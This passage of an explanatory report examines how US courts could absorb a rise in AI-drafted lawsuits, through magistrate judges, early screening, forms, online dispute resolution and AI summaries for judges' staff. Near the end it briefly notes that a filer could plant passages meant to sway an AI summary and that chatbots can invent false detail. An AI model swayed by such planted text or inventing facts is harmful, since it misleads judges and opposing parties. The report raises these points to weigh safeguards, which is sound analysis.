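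He explains the filter with an idea from cryptocurrency called "proof of work", in which a participant earns trust by spending resources. A person who puts real effort into a complaint probably believes in it. Suppose a claim is worth $20,000 and drafting the complaint takes $2,000 worth of effort. Suing makes sense only if the chance of winning is at least 10%. If a chatbot cuts the effort to $200, a 1% chance is enough.

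A court could restore the old threshold by raising its fee by $1,800, but that might shut out poor plaintiffs with strong claims, and well-off plaintiffs with weak claims could still pay. Arbel argues that loans wouldn't solve this problem for people with good cases, because many poor people can't get them and because borrowing makes losing even a good case much more dangerous. Courts could instead demand more detailed complaints, but chatbots are good at producing detail, including false detail, so Arbel expects courts to keep tightening their requirements.

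The evidence so far supports only part of his prediction. Filings have risen, but judges dismissed about the same share of quickly resolved cases after ChatGPT as before. Cohen-Sasson found that judges dismiss AI-written complaints more often than others, so these complaints don't appear to be getting past the plausibility standard. However, a change in legal doctrine could take years to show up in such figures.

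Arbel considers four other responses. Waiting would waste the time courts have to prepare. Banning AI would hurt the people who most need it, and requiring filers to disclose it would soon be as uninformative as requiring them to disclose using a search engine. More money would help, but even giving the courts the country's entire civil legal aid budget, about $2.7 billion, would increase their own budget by only about 30%. Arbel prefers that courts use AI themselves.

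### Magistrate judges and a new lower court

Shah and Levy suggest sending more of the simple cases to magistrate judges. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports that there were 612 magistrate judges in August 2025. District judges appoint them for eight-year terms without Senate confirmation, and the Judicial Conference sets their number. The judiciary could therefore add magistrate judges without a new judgeship law, although Congress would still have to fund them.

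How much work a magistrate judge saves depends on whether both sides consent. If they do, the magistrate judge can decide the whole case, and a district judge never has to read it. Otherwise the magistrate judge can only recommend how to rule on a motion to dismiss, and if either side objects, a district judge has to read the case too. Courts would save the most work by asking for consent at the start, before a second judge has had to read the case.

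Shah and Levy's "simple" categories include antitrust and medical malpractice, so a court that assigned cases by category would send some of the most difficult lawsuits to the track for the easiest ones. To avoid this, a clerk would have to look at each complaint, which would use up some of the time the track saves.

If that isn't enough, Shah and Levy raise the possibility of a new lower court that would sort the simplest cases mostly with AI. Congress would have to create it, so it faces the same obstacle as new judgeships. It also faces a constitutional obstacle, because people are generally entitled to have a judge with life tenure decide a federal lawsuit unless they agree otherwise. If every loser could appeal to a district judge, the new court would save time only when losers accepted its decisions, and they might be less willing to accept decisions made mostly by software.

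State courts can't easily take the cases either. They received 12.5 million civil cases in 2023, up from 11.3 million the year before, according to Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*. That increase is almost five times the number of non-prisoner civil cases federal courts receive in a year. In Los Angeles, where the court has several vacancies, each judge handles nearly 900 cases a year.

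In September 2025 the judiciary sent Congress a more modest proposal, a draft bill that would let magistrate judges handle more minor criminal matters and would adjust the rules for lawsuits between people from different states, U.S. Courts reports. The first change would free some of district judges' time. The second would probably do little about self-represented cases, because most of the growth in those cases has been in civil rights and other claims under federal law.

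### Checking complaints earlier

Judges already check complaints filed with a fee waiver before the defendant has to respond. Extending the check to all self-represented plaintiffs would cover many more cases, because about 64% of those who have sued since ChatGPT's release paid the fee.

Most of the savings from screening every complaint would go to defendants. If a judge dismissed a hopeless complaint in the first week, the defendant would never need to hire a lawyer. The judge would save less time and might even lose some, because screening means finding a complaint's faults without the defendant's arguments, which a judge has when ruling on a motion to dismiss. Judges would also have to read complaints in cases that now end without their involvement, such as immigration delay suits that both sides drop once the agency acts.

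Screening is also riskier for the plaintiff, who may lose before anyone has pointed out what is wrong. A court could reduce this risk by sending the plaintiff a list of the missing facts and allowing one corrected complaint. The man with the credit-report problem could then add the date of his letter, which he already had. Some plaintiffs would let a chatbot invent these facts, but they would be signing specific false statements that the defendant could disprove.

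### Forms, electronic filing and help tools

The federal courts have no complaint form for consumer credit cases. With one, plaintiffs could state from the start when they wrote to the credit bureau, what they enclosed, what the bureau replied and how the error harmed them. A small committee could write the form in a few weeks, and all 94 districts could use it. It would also keep complaints short, though plaintiffs might eventually start attaching long arguments written by chatbots. A form can't make a claim valid if the law doesn't recognize it, and it may fit unusual facts badly, so plaintiffs should remain free to write their own complaints.

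Letting more self-represented people file electronically could also help. They generally need a court's permission to do so, and otherwise bring or mail in paper that staff must scan. The Judicial Conference (2026) listed a memorandum on electronic filing by self-represented litigants on the agenda for its rules committee's January meeting. Electronic filing would save the clerk's office work on each document and spare people a trip to the courthouse, but it would also make it even easier to file dozens of documents in a single case.

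Shah and Levy note that many districts run self-help centers that explain procedure. A court could offer the same guidance through its own chatbot, limited to the federal rules, its local rules and its forms. A plaintiff could use it to learn that his response is due on Friday, or that he may not deliver the complaint himself. This would prevent some of the mistakes that lead to extra orders, missed deadlines and second attempts.

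A court can't give one side legal advice, so a chatbot run by a court couldn't tell people whether they have a good case, which is what they most want to know. Many would ask ChatGPT instead. The court would also need a policy for the chatbot's errors, since it would be unfair for a judge to dismiss a case because someone relied on a wrong deadline the chatbot gave them.

### Online dispute resolution

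In online dispute resolution, the two sides exchange offers and documents through a website, sometimes with a mediator or software suggesting terms. Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, told Law360 that it leads to "far more resolutions of cases". She has an interest in the success of online dispute resolution because she now heads the American Arbitration Association, which provides dispute resolution services. The association and the National Center for State Courts have offered courts nationwide an AI tool for diverting cases.

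McCormack acknowledges that such systems need to connect with government data and that some courts have no technology staff or budget. She suggests that a court start with one type of case and use the results to ask for more money.

Federal courts would have to choose carefully which type of case to send to online bargaining. Credit-report disputes could suit it well, because the documents are few and the bureau can correct the error at little cost. If a plaintiff wants $700,000 for a fall in a store, a website could also show what similar cases have settled for. Online bargaining is a worse fit for a claim that a police officer used excessive force, where the two sides disagree about what happened and the plaintiff may want a public ruling.

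Settling cases earlier could modestly increase the courts' capacity. More than 900 self-represented cases a quarter already settle within 180 days. If they settled in the first month, both sides would save months of filings. But a defendant who expects to win a motion to dismiss has little reason to negotiate early. If courts made early negotiation compulsory, a company could use it to wear down a plaintiff before the case had started.

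### AI for judges' staff

Some appeals courts already use AI on filings from people without lawyers. InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report, quotes Judge Sidney Thomas of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. People without lawyers brought 49% of its appeals last year. Their filings are often handwritten, and the court uses AI to turn them into readable text. The Fifth, Sixth and Ninth Circuits also use AI to check whether tens of thousands of documents follow their formatting and procedural rules.

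These are good first uses because a person can quickly check the result against the original. Diane Robinson, a researcher at the National Center for State Courts, similarly told Law360 that courts should look for tasks that are highly repetitive and prone to error. Alan Albright, a federal district judge in Texas, thinks AI could help organize materials before hearings and opinions, leaving judges more time for the disputed issues (Albright, in *Judges On AI*).

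Arbel would go further and attach an automatic summary to every filing. Some summaries would describe the document in new words, so that "exhibit 182A" becomes "sale agreement of the Tuscaloosa house", and others would extract exact passages, such as the delivery date in a contract. Judges could also ask the system questions in plain English, such as whether a brief mentions the deadline for suing. Arbel compares the system to an earnest lawyer "of middling ability" who is always on call, and says judges should verify any answer that matters.

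Having to check AI summaries limits the time they save. Suppose a 60-page filing takes a law clerk two hours to read. With AI, the clerk spends 10 minutes on the summary and 30 minutes checking the passages it relies on, but one time in five finds a problem and has to read the whole document anyway. The average is 64 minutes (10 + 30 + 0.2 × 120), a saving of 47%. That would help a great deal, but it falls short of the 61% cut in time per docket entry needed to offset the rise in entries from self-represented cases by mid-2025. The saving also applies only to reading, not to hearings or decisions.

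A summary can also leave out the one sentence that makes a claim valid. This is most likely when the sentence comes late in a long, rambling complaint, where a person without a lawyer might put it. A filer could write passages designed to influence the summary. Arbel argues that AI has no stake in the case and so no reason to favor either side's account, but a model can be misled without having a stake. Tools that quote their evidence are safer. In a study by Worledge and colleagues, law students checked default judgments more accurately with such a tool.

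### Can judges draft opinions with AI?

The official account of the Judicial Conference's guidance on AI doesn't support Shah and Levy's reading of it. They write that the guidance, which they date to 2024, prohibits federal judges from using AI to draft opinions, and they conclude that the courts can't respond to AI-assisted filings with AI of their own.

In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) said that a judiciary task force had written interim guidance and sent it to all federal courts on July 31, 2025. The office described the guidance as "general, non-technical suggestions" meant to allow courts to use and experiment with AI. The task force cautioned judges against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI and recommended extreme caution in using it on new legal questions. It also told them to verify everything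 AI produces and reminded them that they are accountable for it. The letter does not mention a ban on drafting with AI.

The judiciary has not published the guidance, so the letter isn't conclusive. But the office sent the letter after two judges had acknowledged that AI was used to prepare court documents containing errors, so it would have had strong reason to tell the senator if the guidance had banned AI drafting. Shah and Levy may have confused a warning about delegating decisions with a ban on drafting, or relied on an earlier document that the letter doesn't describe.

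Other guidance is also permissive. The Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, published guidelines in which a group of judges and legal experts list drafting among the tasks AI can help with (Reed Smith's *Navigating AI in the Judiciary*). New York's state courts told judges and staff in October 2025 that AI can be useful for drafting and summarizing long documents, but may produce fabricated or biased results (Bloomberg Government's *NY Court System Issues Rules for AI Use by Judges, Staff* (2025)).

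The federal rules may change soon. Thomas, who leads the task force, said after the Judicial Conference's September 2026 meeting that it had identified more than 60 issues and prepared 30 recommendations. InternetUA reports that more are due within a year. Formal rulemaking is slower. In October 2025 the judiciary had no AI proposals pending for the rules of civil procedure, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are close to shelving their main AI rulemaking project.

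### How many judges use it

Jaitley and colleagues, who include a federal district judge, carried out the best survey so far. In December 2025 they emailed a short questionnaire to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, and 112 (22.3%) replied.

More than 60% of the judges who replied had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. The most common use was legal research (30.0%), followed by reviewing documents (15.5%). One in three judges permitted AI in their chambers, and 20.4% formally prohibited it. These differences suggest that no national ban was in force, although a ban on drafting alone could still allow research.

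The 60% figure has a sampling error of about nine points either way, but the missing replies add much more uncertainty. The true share in the sample could be anywhere from 14%, if none of the judges who didn't reply had ever used AI at work, to 91%, if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but judges interested in AI may have been more willing to answer. Bankruptcy judges, who don't handle these lawsuits, were also the most likely to reply.

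Asked about AI training, 45.5% of judges said their court administration had offered none, and another 15.7% weren't sure. When courts offered training, three out of four judges attended. Judges were almost evenly divided between optimism and concern about AI in the courts.

### Would machine screening hurt people without lawyers?

An AI tool that looks for weak complaints would probably flag those written by people without lawyers most often, because they are more likely to leave out facts, use the wrong legal terms or tell the story in a confusing order. If the tool wrongly marked 5% of these complaints as hopeless, and judges followed its assessment, about 2,000 plaintiffs a year would lose a case that deserved a closer look. Arbel also cites scholars who argue for a right to a human decision, and experiments in which people considered human judges fairer than automated ones.

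Jeffrey Sutton, a judge on the Sixth Circuit, has answered this concern for his court's tools. He said the AI check leads the clerk's office to ask people to correct and resubmit a document, and doesn't decide whether to reject an appeal. This is a good answer for format checks, because a person who learns about a missing signature on the first day is better off than one who learns about it from a dismissal, provided the notice is clear and allows enough time. But it wouldn't cover a tool that assessed whether a claim was plausible, because the plaintiff can't correct the software's mistakes.

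Arbel replies that the alternatives hurt the same people more. He calls higher fees and stricter pleading standards a "blind algorithm" because they shut people out without considering their cases. He also argues that overworked judges are no safeguard, citing one study in which appeals courts examined civil cases less closely after a surge in other work, and another in which judges with fewer cases put more effort into each one. If AI saves judges time on paperwork, plaintiffs without lawyers may benefit most.

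This argument is persuasive for summaries and transcription, as long as judges spend the saved time on the cases. It is a weaker defense of screening, because courts could adopt AI and raise barriers too. A tool that makes dismissals faster could itself become one of Arbel's thermostats.

Courts could measure this danger before using such a tool. They could run it on complaints from closed cases that survived a motion to dismiss and count how many it marked as hopeless, with separate counts for people with and without lawyers. They would also have to include complaints that judges dismissed but appeals courts later revived. Otherwise the tool could score well by repeating the judges' mistakes.
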